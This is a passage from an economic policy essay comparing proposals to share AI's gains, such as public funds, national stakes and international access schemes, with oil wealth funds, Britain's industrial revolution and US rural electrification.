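| Anthropic's three scenarios | Taxpayers, with help from AI companies | Account holders, and perhaps a public fund | Account holders and displaced workers | Workers whose pay falls but who don't qualify for help | Policy paper, with $350 million for research and fellowships |
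| Sanders's 50% stake | Existing shareholders | A federal fund | Everyone in the US | People abroad | In committee, and lapses in early January unless Congress passes it |
| Federal stakes, including 5% of OpenAI | Shareholders of the companies that agree | The government or account holders | Not settled | Not settled | Talks, with no terms reported |
| Trump Accounts | Taxpayers, families and donors | Children | Children under 18 | Adults, and children whose accounts nobody claims | Over $9 billion deposited |

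Sanders's bill had one sponsor and had not moved past the Senate Finance Committee when BillTrack50 (2026) last updated its record. The OpenAI stake might also need an act of Congress. Of the five, only the children's accounts have money in them, and Congress created them for reasons mostly unrelated to AI.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

Sanders and OpenAI both point to Alaska, where every resident gets a yearly cheque from oil money. Norway and Britain struck oil at about the same time and made different choices.

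| | What the public owned | How it protected the money | What citizens received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Oil under state land | The constitution sends at least a quarter of oil royalties to a fund and protects the principal | A yearly dividend, $1,000 in 2025 |
| Norway | Oil under the seabed, and stakes in the fields and the main oil company | State oil income goes to a fund that invests abroad, and governments aim to spend about 3% of it a year | Public services, with no cheque |
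| Britain | Oil under the seabed, and for a time a state oil company | It had no national fund | Lower taxes or higher spending at the time |

Britain's North Sea oil shows that public ownership guarantees little. The Crown owned the oil, and revenue reached about £12 billion in 1984–85, but the money went into the general budget and successive governments spent it. Shetland did better, as its council controlled the site where the companies wanted to land their oil, bargained for payments, and set up a trust for the islanders that still exists.

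Alaska has protected its fund's savings better than the dividend it pays residents. The fund holds over $89 billion, according to the official summary of Sanders's bill, or about $120,000 per resident. A 5% payout would give each resident roughly $6,000, but Alaskans got $1,000 each because the legislature now spends most of the yearly payout on the state budget. Norway has never paid its citizens a dividend from its fund, but its spending rule has survived several changes of government, partly because parties across the spectrum agreed to it early.

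AI is harder to tax than oil because an oil field can't move, while an AI company can move its profits, its staff and eventually its headquarters. Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits, and they keep drilling because the oil is there and the state shares the cost through generous deductions. Sanders's bill would still tax an AI company that moved abroad if people in the United States continued to manage and control it, or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. It would not cover a new company that a foreigner starts abroad. Competition between countries for AI companies therefore limits every national tax on profits. It limits consumption taxes less, because a company's customers stay where they are when it moves.

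The public also owned the oil before anyone drilled for it. Sanders's bill similarly calls AI a public resource, because companies trained their models on "humanity's collective intelligence". Writers and programmers have a case for payment, but the books and code belonged to particular people, many of them foreign, and much of an AI system's value comes from chips and engineering that private investors paid for. A state that takes half of a company it never owned would face years in court. The more modest lesson from Norway is toraise money through taxes, which brought in a large part of its oil money and don't require a state to have owned anything.

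### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government with shares in OpenAI would gain from the release of a profitable model, but it may also have to decide whether that model is safe to release. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised this conflict. The report that the company had discussed a 5% government stake came days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argued that a state that owns AI companies will never let them fail.

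The seriousness of the conflict depends on the size of the stake. The federal government already has an interest in OpenAI's success, because it taxes company profits at 21%. A 5% stake in the after-tax profits would add about 4 percentage points to the government's share, while a 50% stake would add nearly 40. A small stake without votes would therefore change the government's incentives only slightly. How the government acquired the stake might matter more, since a company that offers it shares while officials are deciding on the company's product is close to buying a favour. A law that set the same terms for every developer would remove most of that problem.

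Governments can assign ownership and regulation to separate bodies. When Norway created its state oil company in 1972, it gave regulation to a new directorate. Sanders's bill would give the shares to a commission whose members the president could remove only for cause. It would also ban using the fund for bailouts, though Congress could still rescue a company with other money.

Sanders would answer that the fund is meant to give the public influence, including the ability to slow AI down. The bill would let the fund's board members put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. But a vote to hold back a lucrative model would also cut everyone's dividend. Voters who relied on the money might object, just as Alaskans object when politicians cut their dividends.

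### Volatile payments

Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A fund that held only AI shares could be more volatile. Under Sanders's plan, the fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any loss in their value. His office says the companies would bear the losses and the government would not, but that is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

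Averaging the fund's value over several years would make payments fall more gradually. Sanders's bill would set the payment at 5% of the fund's average value over a single year, so if AI shares halved and stayed down, a $1,030 payment would soon fall to $515. With a five-year average, it would fall to about $930 in the first year, and households would have time to adjust.

People could lose their wages to AI while the fund's shares fell, because the profits could go to a start-up, a foreign developer or businesses that use cheap AI. The insurance argument assumes that they would go to the companies in the fund. Diversification reduces this risk, so OpenAI's version of the fund, which would also invest in firms that adopt AI, would be less exposed to it than Sanders's. Nobody should live on such a payment alone, however broad the fund. A basic income funded by a consumption tax would be steadier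 and far larger. A year's payout from Sanders's $7 trillion fund would cover about one month of a basic income of $1,000 a month.

### People outside the border

All of these plans are for people in the US. Anthropic says it focused on the US because it is an American company, and hopes to discuss the same questions with other governments. The limit is most awkward for Sanders's bill, which claims AI's wealth for the public on the ground that all of humanity created the knowledge behind it. The bill would pay only US residents, so a novelist in Lagos whose books were used to train a model would get nothing.

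Other countries can tax what their residents spend on AI, and those with savings can buy shares in American AI companies. Norway's oil fund already owns part of most large listed technology firms, so Norwegians will collect some of AI's profits without having built a leading model. A government that struggles to pay its teachers can't afford such investments, and its residents spend so little on AI that a tax on it would raise almost nothing.

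## The case for sharing AI between countries

National taxes and wealth funds leave out most of the world's people, so three groups want governments and companies to share AI, or the money from it, across borders. Each group would share something different because each wants a different result.

Development advocates want faster growth and better public services in poor countries. They care more about whether a sharing scheme helps a clinic treat more patients than about who built the software. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN projection that, at the current pace, the number of people in extreme poverty will fall only 16% by 2030, to 590 million.

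Advocates of self-determination want poorer countries to build AI and set their own rules for it. If a foreign model handles patients' languages badly, a government without engineers or computers can do little except complain to the supplier. Duke Deep Tech, a university programme, argued after an event on sharing compute that taking part in discussions about AI does little for a country that lacks the means to build and oversee it.

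Strategists in the leading states want allies, customers and compliance with safety rules. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, the United States treats AI as a source of economic growth and as central to national security, while China treats it as infrastructure for diplomacy. Either might share AI with countries that can offer minerals, ports or a large market, but the poorest countries often cannot.

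If each group had $100 million to spend, the first might connect villages to the internet, the second might train engineers and rent them computers, and the third might lend foreign governments money to buy its own companies' products.

### Cheaper subscriptions

A low-income country is one where average income is at most $1,145 a year. Someone earning that much would spend about 5% of their income on OpenAI's Indian plan, which costs slightly under $5 a month, or about a fifth on ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. An American earning $85,000 a year spends 0.3% on the $20 plan. For the person in the low-income country to spend the same share, a subscription would have to cost less than 30 cents a month.

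A company can afford to charge less in poor countries if customers there would otherwise buy nothing and their payments cover the cost of serving them. But someone in Boston can pretend to be in India to get the lower price by connecting through a server there, and a developer that already loses money on each user will hesitate to cut prices further. If the price were 30 cents a month, someone else would probably have to pay part of the cost.

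Governments or charities could do that, as donors already do for vaccines. Paying the full Indian price for 50 million people would cost nearly $3 billion a year. Governments also tend to subsidise their own companies. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances foreign purchases of American products, authorised nearly $8 million for AI technologies between January 2020 and September 2023. Loans help a ministry spread its costs, but it still has to repay them.

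A subscription is also of limited use to a local company that wants to build a product on the model, because such companies pay by the token. In January 2025, putting a million tokens into Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million out cost $18, or about 17% of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person. Models of similar ability have since become cheaper.

### Shared computers

A compute pool would give developers in poorer countries time on computers that they couldn't afford to buy. Member governments would pay into it, and a committee would allocate the time according to where applicants live and what they plan to build. The pool could own its machines or rent them from cloud companies. Renting lets the pool change each user's allowance quickly. It also lets the cloud company cut users off and check the type of work to make sure nobody is training a dangerous model.

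The US, Britain and the European Union already fund public computers for their own researchers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposed a similar international program based in India, whose public payment system brought cheap digital payments to a huge population. Indian supercomputers would host models in many languages, and partner countries would receive training for their officials and credits for computing time. The proposal also included patent pools, in which owners license AI techniques together on easier terms.

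*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes letting compute, algorithms and data flow to developing countries under controls. It models this on the World Trade Organization's rules on technology transfer, which require rich members to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries but set no amounts.

Pools can help people adapt existing models, but they are far too small to train a leading one. Dennis and colleagues estimated that the computing for a single training run cost $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and they expected the cost to reach perhaps $1 billion by 2027. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could still build a competitive model if they pooled their computers, staff and data.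 Such a pool would give its members an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. It would do less for countries that had nothing to contribute, unless the members chose to admit them anyway.

### A global fund

A global fund could collect money from AI developers and the states that host them, then make grants for electricity, internet connections or AI tools. Or it could buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends, like a national wealth fund. But a fund that started with $3 billion and earned the 1.2% dividend yield typical of large American companies would pay out only $36 million a year. To pay out more, it would need far more capital or permission to sell shares.

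The members would also have to agree on how to divide the money. Splitting $3 billion equally among 130 developing countries would give each $23 million, which is about 10 cents for each Nigerian and almost $2,000 for each person in Nauru. Dividing it by population would give each person less than 50 cents, too little to connect anybody to the internet, so the fund would have to choose a few places where the money could make a difference. Grants to governments might be lost to corruption, while paying citizens directly would mean that foreigners decide how money is spent in someone else's country.

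*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) suggests a legal route to such a fund. States would first sign a treaty setting out shared aims and procedures, then negotiate protocols containing the obligations, possibly including one on access to AI and another on sharing its benefits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect governments to accept and honour redistribution more readily if they commit before the gains arrive, which is also the reasoning behind the windfall clause. But they would have states negotiate the safety protocol first because the risks could be so severe. A leading state could then sign the treaty and the safety protocol but never agree to the benefit-sharing protocol, which would cost it money.

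### Access in return for safety rules

Strategists argue that a leading state could gain from sharing the benefits of AI. It could offer other countries AI services, money or security help if, in return, they accept safety standards, allow inspections or stop trying to build frontier AI themselves.

Suppose a country that trails in AI can join the race at a cost of 15 and has a one in five chance of winning a prize worth 100. Racing is worth 5 to it on average, so it should accept any offer above 5 to stay out. If the leader would pay the same sum to a country that raced and lost, the offer would have to exceed 25, because the country would give up the payment only if it raced and won. If the leader instead shares chips or training methods, and these double the follower's chance of winning, racing becomes more attractive and the offer has to be even larger.

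| Smallest offer that keeps the follower out of the race | One chance in five of winning | Two chances in five |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pays only if the follower stays out | 5 | 25 |
| Leader pays even if the follower races and loses | 25 | 62.5 |

Dennis and colleagues cite game-theory models in which sharing technology can also make a race worse by narrowing the gap between leader and follower. Conditional payments don't have that drawback, but the follower has to believe the leader will pay. If the follower sees only a one-in-three chance of that, the leader has to offer 15 instead of 5.

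The conditions can also apply to the AI itself. A supplier can offer a model a generation behind its best one, limit what the model will answer, or monitor how people use it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the US and its allies build frontier AI together and considers two ways for members to use it. In one, users everywhere connect to a central service. In the other, a licensed organisation in each member state receives a copy of the model and runs the service there. Local copies would leave members less exposed to US decisions, but each copy would give spies another place to steal the model from.

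Safety conditions need not apply to everything a country receives. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines three elements: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Such a scheme could give money, training and a crop-disease app to almost any country, while strictly controlling a model that could help someone design a virus. This is a better starting point than a single agreement covering everything, because a country that refuses inspections could still get help for its farmers.

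### What governments have offered

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). They disagreed about how much human rights should matter, but access to AI came up repeatedly, and *Dialogue as Governance* describes it as the theme most likely to produce commitments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, while almost every other group ranked safety first.

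The Dialogue couldn't turn that interest into obligations. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), published shortly before the Dialogue opened, explains that it is not a regulator. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) adds that the UN has no authority to enforce what participants promise there, and that the US stayed away or took little part. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

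India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed its voluntary closing declaration. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for a global fund to build AI skills, data and computing in developing countries. The same amount would buy about 50 million people the Indian ChatGPT plan for a year.

The US has concentrated on selling its AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, using existing federal loans and guarantees. In December his administration launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Its first call for projects offered three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. The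 first project would speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. This may be useful, but it won't give many people in Panama access to AI.

China presents itself as the more generous partner. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up its World AI Cooperation Organization, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. In *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Wang and Chen (2026) cite Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, as saying that China was training developing countries through the UN and that open-source models let them adapt AI to local needs. He did not say how much money was involved. Participants in a July discussion at Brookings thought the new organisation was more about appearances than commitments, and noted that few African countries had joined. Some suggested that China had helped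 other countries more through the models its companies publish than through its diplomacy.

| Offer | What it would pay for | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners (2023) | AI projects for development in Africa | £80 million (about $100 million) |
| US-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (2024) | Training and wider access | $100 million pledged |
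| US Export-Import Bank (2020–2023) | Purchases of American AI | Nearly $8 million authorised |
| Pax Silica (2026) | Secure supply chains | At most $150 million on offer |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Cooperation and training | No sum named |
| Proposed UN fund (2026) | Skills, data and computing | $3 billion requested |

Excluding the UN's request, the sums total less than $400 million over several years, and some of that is trade finance. The total is about 0.005% of the $7 trillion that the world could spend on data centres by 2030, according to a McKinsey estimate cited in Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. Private investment is larger. For example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. But private investors expect a return.

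### Nineteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for AI developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not available again until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, describes the episode.

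The Pax Silica summit took place in Washington on 25 and 26 June, while the models were still unavailable. Ten new partners joined, but according to the Brookings discussion, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to leading American models. Some participants added that several companies were turning to Chinese models, or combining them with American ones, where American products were harder to get or afford.

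A government can have good reasons to hold back a model. If the model finds software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, a few weeks' delay gives hospitals and power companies a head start on attackers. Losing the best model for nineteen days is a modest loss for most users, who can go back to an older one. Withdrawals do more lasting harm by making it difficult to plan. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so a foreign tax office that relies on an American model cannot know what might trigger the next withdrawal.

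In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) call on the G7, a group of rich democracies, to give enforceable guarantees of safe and lasting access to compute, data, models and platforms. No government would sign a guarantee that made it keep supplying a dangerous model, so the guarantees would need an exception for emergencies. To keep that exception from undermining the guarantees, a supplier that suspended access to a model could be required to keep the previous one running and justify the suspension to an outside panel within a fixed time. The recipient could also keep an open-weight model on its own servers as a backup.

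China proposed its own controls on 16 October. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and later open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk noted in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

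If the draft becomes law, a country will find it easier to rent a restricted Chinese model than to run one itself. Renting suits advocates of development, who want a clinic to have AI now, but not advocates of self-determination, because a supplier can switch off a rented model more easily than one the country runs itself. The exemption for open models is therefore the most valuable part of the draft for poorer countries. It helps them only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing good open models, and the Brookings participants saw commercial pressure pushing those companies to release models in stages.

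### Whether sharing would help or trap the recipients

The sums committed so far support the objection that governments won't pay. Rich countries rarely meet their aid targets, and large-scale sharing of AI would also mean helping possible competitors. Dennis and colleagues reply that some useful steps don't need a grand agreement. Internet cables and narrow tools for health or farming cost relatively little, carry few security risks and can win customers for the donor's companies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that AI could produce gains large enough to pay for far more redistribution than voters have accepted before. The first reply is persuasive for small projects. The second is less persuasive because it only addresses what governments could afford, and lack of money has seldom been the reason rich countries fell short on aid.

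The security objection applies to only some kinds of sharing, and other kinds make the giver safer. The US gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide. AI that finds and repairs software flaws might be worth sharing for a similar reason, since criminals can use a weakly defended foreign network to attack targets elsewhere. But the same AI may also help to exploit those flaws, so the supplier would have to separate the two uses or restrict who can run it.

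The concern about coercion is harder to dismiss. A leading state could block chip sales that companies would otherwise have made, then offer to relax the ban in return for political support and call this sharing. A fair assessment would compare the offer with what the recipient could have bought without the ban. A generous deal can also become coercive years later, once the recipient depends on the service. Some contracts make this more likely, for instance by requiring the recipient to use one company's cloud or forbidding it to develop competing models.

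Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that sharing is likely to strengthen the US and China because those two states decide what to share and with whom. They also argue that poorer countries will face growing pressure to pick a side. In the short run, a country with a cheap American or Chinese service is often still better off than one with nothing. But if the service drives local companies out of business, the country will have less bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

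Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India as a state with enough leverage to bargain for better terms, since it was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. India could demand help with building its own AI as well as access to finished models. But Malawi has no such leverage, and India might bargain only for its own people. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore recommends coalitions of countries that share a particular need, such as cloud computing or training. Countries that bought together could insist on the right to move their data to another supplier, and could use competition between American and Chinese companies to get better terms.

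Aneja and Gupta question the assumption that more access is good in itself. They point out that AI is unreliable, that the companies selling it may gain more than the people using it, and that governments can use it to watch their citizens. A school can gain access to AI and still be worse off, for example if it replaces a teacher with a poor chatbot. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes commissioning a review, led by developing countries, of how AI affects those countries once people start using it. Sharing money instead of AI avoids part of the problem, because a ministry that doubts a chatbot will help its pupils can hire teachers.

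## Whether earlier gains spread by themselves: industrial Britain and rural electricity

Governments have offered other countries very little, so for now most people's gains from AI will depend on markets and on what they can press their own governments to provide. Britain's industrial revolution is one test of how far each can spread gains. Machines eventually made nearly everyone in Britain richer. People who trust markets expect that to happen without much help, while people who emphasize public pressure think it took votes, unions and the fear of unrest. Rural electrification in the United States is a different test, because the market had brought electricity to towns but largely stopped before reaching farms.

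### Sixty years of slow wages

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared what British workers produced with what they earned. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages, which allow for changes in prices, rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the misery of English workers came out in 1845, when conditions were starting to improve. Owners of capital did much better during the slow period, as their yearly return rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth.

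Allen's explanation, which doesn't assume that anyone acted badly, is that new methods were of little use without mills, machines and workers' houses, and that in most trades an owner could not substitute one input for another. He puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810. Suppose, in the production function introduced earlier, that capital starts with a quarter of income and that better methods let each worker do the work of 1.1 workers. If capital stays the same, output rises by 7%, wages fall by 4% and the owners' income rises by 40%. If capital then also grows by 10%, output, wages and profits all end up 10% higher than at the start.

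So wages could not rise until capital caught up, and capital could grow only as fast as people saved. Workers on average saved nothing, so the savings came from landlords and capitalists. As their incomes rose, investment went from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. High profits paid for the investment that eventually ended the pause. Allen fitted his model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between.

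Population growth made the wait longer, since every new worker needed equipment and a home. When Allen removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared. In *Considering the Counterfactual*, Crafts and Mills also found that population shocks were largely responsible for the very slow growth of wages. But Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, and by then wages were keeping up.

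Economic historians still disagree about how much workers gained. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) recalculated the rise in output per worker as 39% using Allen's method and 38% using newer data. He also listed rival estimates of the rise in real wages. Allen's figure of 12% came from Charles Feinstein, whose wage data give 18% when combined with Allen's price index. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf found a much larger rise, and Gregory Clark found an even larger one.

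| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Increase |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data used by Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, workers gained at least as much as the economy did. Allen replied that some of Clark's changes to the price index made it worse, and that wages pause even in Clark's series, though less markedly. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher wage series. He still rejects the idea that owners took the gains from workers, because cloth got cheaper much faster than bread did. A mill owner compares the wage with the price of cloth, while a weaver compares it with the price of bread, so labour's share of national income could stay steady or rise even when wages bought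 little more food. Crafts estimates that share at 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Profits took a growing share too, but at the expense of landowners.

Crafts concludes that industrial Britain is not a precedent for a traumatic shock from labour-saving machines. He is persuasive about income shares, but workers' living standards depended on their real earnings, which rose by only 14% in the sixty years to 1830 on the wage series he uses. Output per worker rose by 25%, so there was little gain to share, and workers' earnings grew only a little over half as much as output per worker.

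### The handloom weavers

Those averages include handloom weavers, whom machines first helped and then ruined, as Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. In the early 1700s it took over 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 it took 300. Yarn became cheap, which created more work for weavers, and they did very well for about twenty years. In 1806 they earned about 240 pence a week, twice as much as a factory worker. By 1820 they earned 99 pence, less than a factory worker, and their real wages had more than halved.

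The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' collapse, and the protests that followed, probably persuaded him.

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from the episode that workers share in the gains from technology under two conditions. First, the technology has to create enough work for people elsewhere, as mechanical spinning did for weavers, or give them new tasks. By their account, new tasks did not become widespread until after about 1850. Second, workers need the power to claim a share. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

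By their own figures, Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, and the first power looms had hardly been faster than hand ones. Machines therefore can't account for all of the fall in wages up to that point. Weaving was easy to learn, and the good years had drawn in tens of thousands of people, so overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall. The power loom then prevented the trade from ever recovering. By 1830 weavers earned 75 pence a week.

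The dates also count against the view that workers must have political power before their pay can rise. By Crafts's figures, real earnings rose by 35% between 1830 and 1860, slightly more than output per worker, but Parliament did not give the vote to large numbers of working men until 1867. Allen's model gets the timing of wage growth roughly right without including unions or voters. Capital accumulation explains the rise in the average wage better than political power does.

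But the recovery in average wages by 1850 came too late for a man who was thirty in 1806 and knew only how to weave. Higher pay also couldn't fix poor sanitation. In parts of Manchester, 33 privies served 7,095 people. Allen's model helps to explain why, since capital was scarce and builders put up cities as cheaply as they could. But a family can't buy a sewer out of its wages, so somebody has to tax the town to build one. Acemoglu and Johnson's emphasis on power is most convincing on sanitation and on compensation, which the weavers asked Parliament to help them get and mostly went without.

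### Riots and the election of 1831

Under Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites gave people the vote to prevent revolution, voters who had seen unrest up close should have been readier to support reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested this prediction with the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and ended the following spring, so most of them fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on a bill to extend the vote, which the Whigs and a few Radicals supported and nearly all Tories opposed.

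Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies, an average of 9.5 per constituency. They compared the share of seats that reformers won in each constituency, controlling for earlier Whig support, corruption, local jobs and many other factors. Across England, that share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831.

| Method | Estimated effect of riots on reformers' share of seats | Portion of the 13.7-point gain it would explain |
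|---|---|---|
| Comparing places with more and fewer riots | 0.47 points for each riot | About a third |
| Matching similar places with and without several riots | About 14 points where there was more than one riot | About three-quarters |
| Using distance from where the riots began | 2.5 points for each riot | More than all of it |

Aidt and Franck say that the first estimate explains about half of the gain, but 0.47 times 9.5 is only 4.5 points. The last estimate relies on the riots having spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent. It uses a constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks to predict its number of riots, and ideally that distance would have no other connection with how people voted. Taken literally, the estimate means that the reformers would have lost ground without the riots. It is also fragile, because distance predicted the riots only weakly once Aidt and Franck allowed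 for latitude and longitude.

We can be more confident about the direction of the effect than about its size. Riots near a constituency did not predict its election result in 1830, before most of the riots had happened. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no detectable difference in 1831, so people seem to have reacted to what they saw for themselves.

Fear was one cause among several. The election was only one of five hurdles the bill had to clear, and the Whig leaders had wanted reform long before the riots. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would have reformed itself eventually, but not in 1832. In a later paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), they studied the Commons vote of March 1831, which the bill survived by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support mattered a good deal, and that some members backed the bill because their own counties would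 gain seats.

The rioters got very little. They mostly wanted better wages and an end to threshing machines, and the government sent troops. The Reform Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters were people with property. Aidt and Franck think existing voters feared an alliance between the rioters and discontented people higher up in society, and broke it up by giving the vote to the better-off. The elite responded to pressure but chose whom to satisfy. If people threaten the owners of AI, the owners could likewise make concessions to a more convenient group instead.

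### Electricity reaches the farms

By 1930 almost every major American city and town had electricity, but only 10% of farms did. Lines cost about $2,000 a mile, and there were few customers along each mile to pay for them. Some farmers organized their own service. MNopedia describes a cooperative formed in 1914 by farmers in Yellow Medicine County, Minnesota, which connected 26 farms by December. Its members had to pay for everything themselves, including the poles.

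In May 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order. According to *Rural Electrification Administration 1934-1941*, the agency first looked for private power companies as partners, but they were unable or unwilling to accept its terms. Kitchens and Fishback (2013), in *Flip the Switch*, explain that many companies thought they would lose money at the low rates the agency required. About 90% of the REA's loans went instead to customer-owned cooperatives. Some companies then sent people to farmers' meetings to ask loaded questions about what would happen if the cooperative failed, although a farmer risked only a $5 membership fee.

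A cooperative could borrow for 25 years at about 3%, the federal government's own borrowing rate, when similar private loans cost 6%. To qualify, it needed a map, an engineer, a lawyer, permission to cross people's land and a contract for cheap wholesale power. Power made up about three-quarters of a cooperative's payments, and the agency turned down projects when the wholesale price was too high. The agency also trained managers, checked the accounts and wrote a model law on cooperatives, which 23 states had passed by 1940. Members could take out separate five-year loans to wire their homes.

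The agency's engineers found ways to space the poles twice as far apart and leave out bulky hardware, which cut the cost of a line to $850 a mile. A typical project used a $230,000 loan to build 250 miles of line for 800 customers, or just under $290 per customer. Repaying that over 25 years at 3% would cost each customer about $17 a year. It would cost $22 at the private rate of 6%, and $49 with lines at the old price. The cheaper lines saved customers far more than the cheap credit, although few cooperatives could have built any lines without the credit.

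By 1940 the loans had paid for over 250,000 miles of line and connected more than 956,000 farms, more than anyone had connected in the previous 53 years. By 1950 over 90% of farms had electricity, and the Rural Electrification Administration's own history puts the eventual figure above 98%.

Private companies would presumably have reached more farms eventually. Before the Depression, they had tripled the share of farms with electricity, from 3.2% in 1925 to 10% in 1930. But if the share had kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year from 1935, it would have reached only about 31% by 1950. Companies might have sped up as lines got cheaper, but the lower cost was the public agency's doing.

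To measure what farmers gained, Kitchens and Fishback compared changes during the 1930s in American counties that received more in loans with changes in those that received less. They allowed for distance from the existing grid, because the agency preferred projects close to it. The loans raised crop output per farm and per acre and helped prevent declines in land values and in the number of farms, but had little effect on the rest of the local economy. Kitchens and Fishback also checked changes in the 1920s and found no sign that the counties that later got loans had already been doing better.

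The study measured output and land values, not farming families' incomes. Where electricity keeps up the price of land, the landowner benefits first, and a tenant may pay some of the gain back in rent. On the other hand, output leaves out much of what changed at home. The agency estimated that a family of five spent over 300 hours a year fetching water and walked 350 miles to do it. The agency was promoting its own programme and may have overstated these figures, but even half as much would be a lot of work.

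The program cost taxpayers little. Compared with what private lenders would have charged for the risk, the low interest rate was worth 18–26% of the sum lent when the agency made the loans. Yet in 1960 fewer than 1% of the loans were more than 30 days behind. Either private lenders had overestimated the risk, or the agency's close supervision reduced it. Public lending worked because the lines were a sound investment that nobody else would make on terms farmers could afford. The case is weaker evidence about political leverage. Farmers could vote, unlike the Swing rioters, but Roosevelt also had another reason to act, because he wanted to create jobs in a depression.

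### What changes when machines need no workers

Britain's wages recovered because factory owners and workers depended on each other. As owners reinvested their profits, they competed for workers to run the new machines. Something similar could happen as long as AI still needs people to work with it, and perhaps sooner than it did in Britain. Steam had its largest effect on British productivity nearly a century after James Watt's patent, and early factory owners had to finance their growth largely from local savings, whereas AI companies can raise money all over the world.

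Trammell and Patel argued that under full automation, extra machines would replace workers instead of increasing demand for them. The long wait for wages to rise that Allen described would then not end on its own, and the best historical argument for relying on the market to spread the gains would no longer apply.

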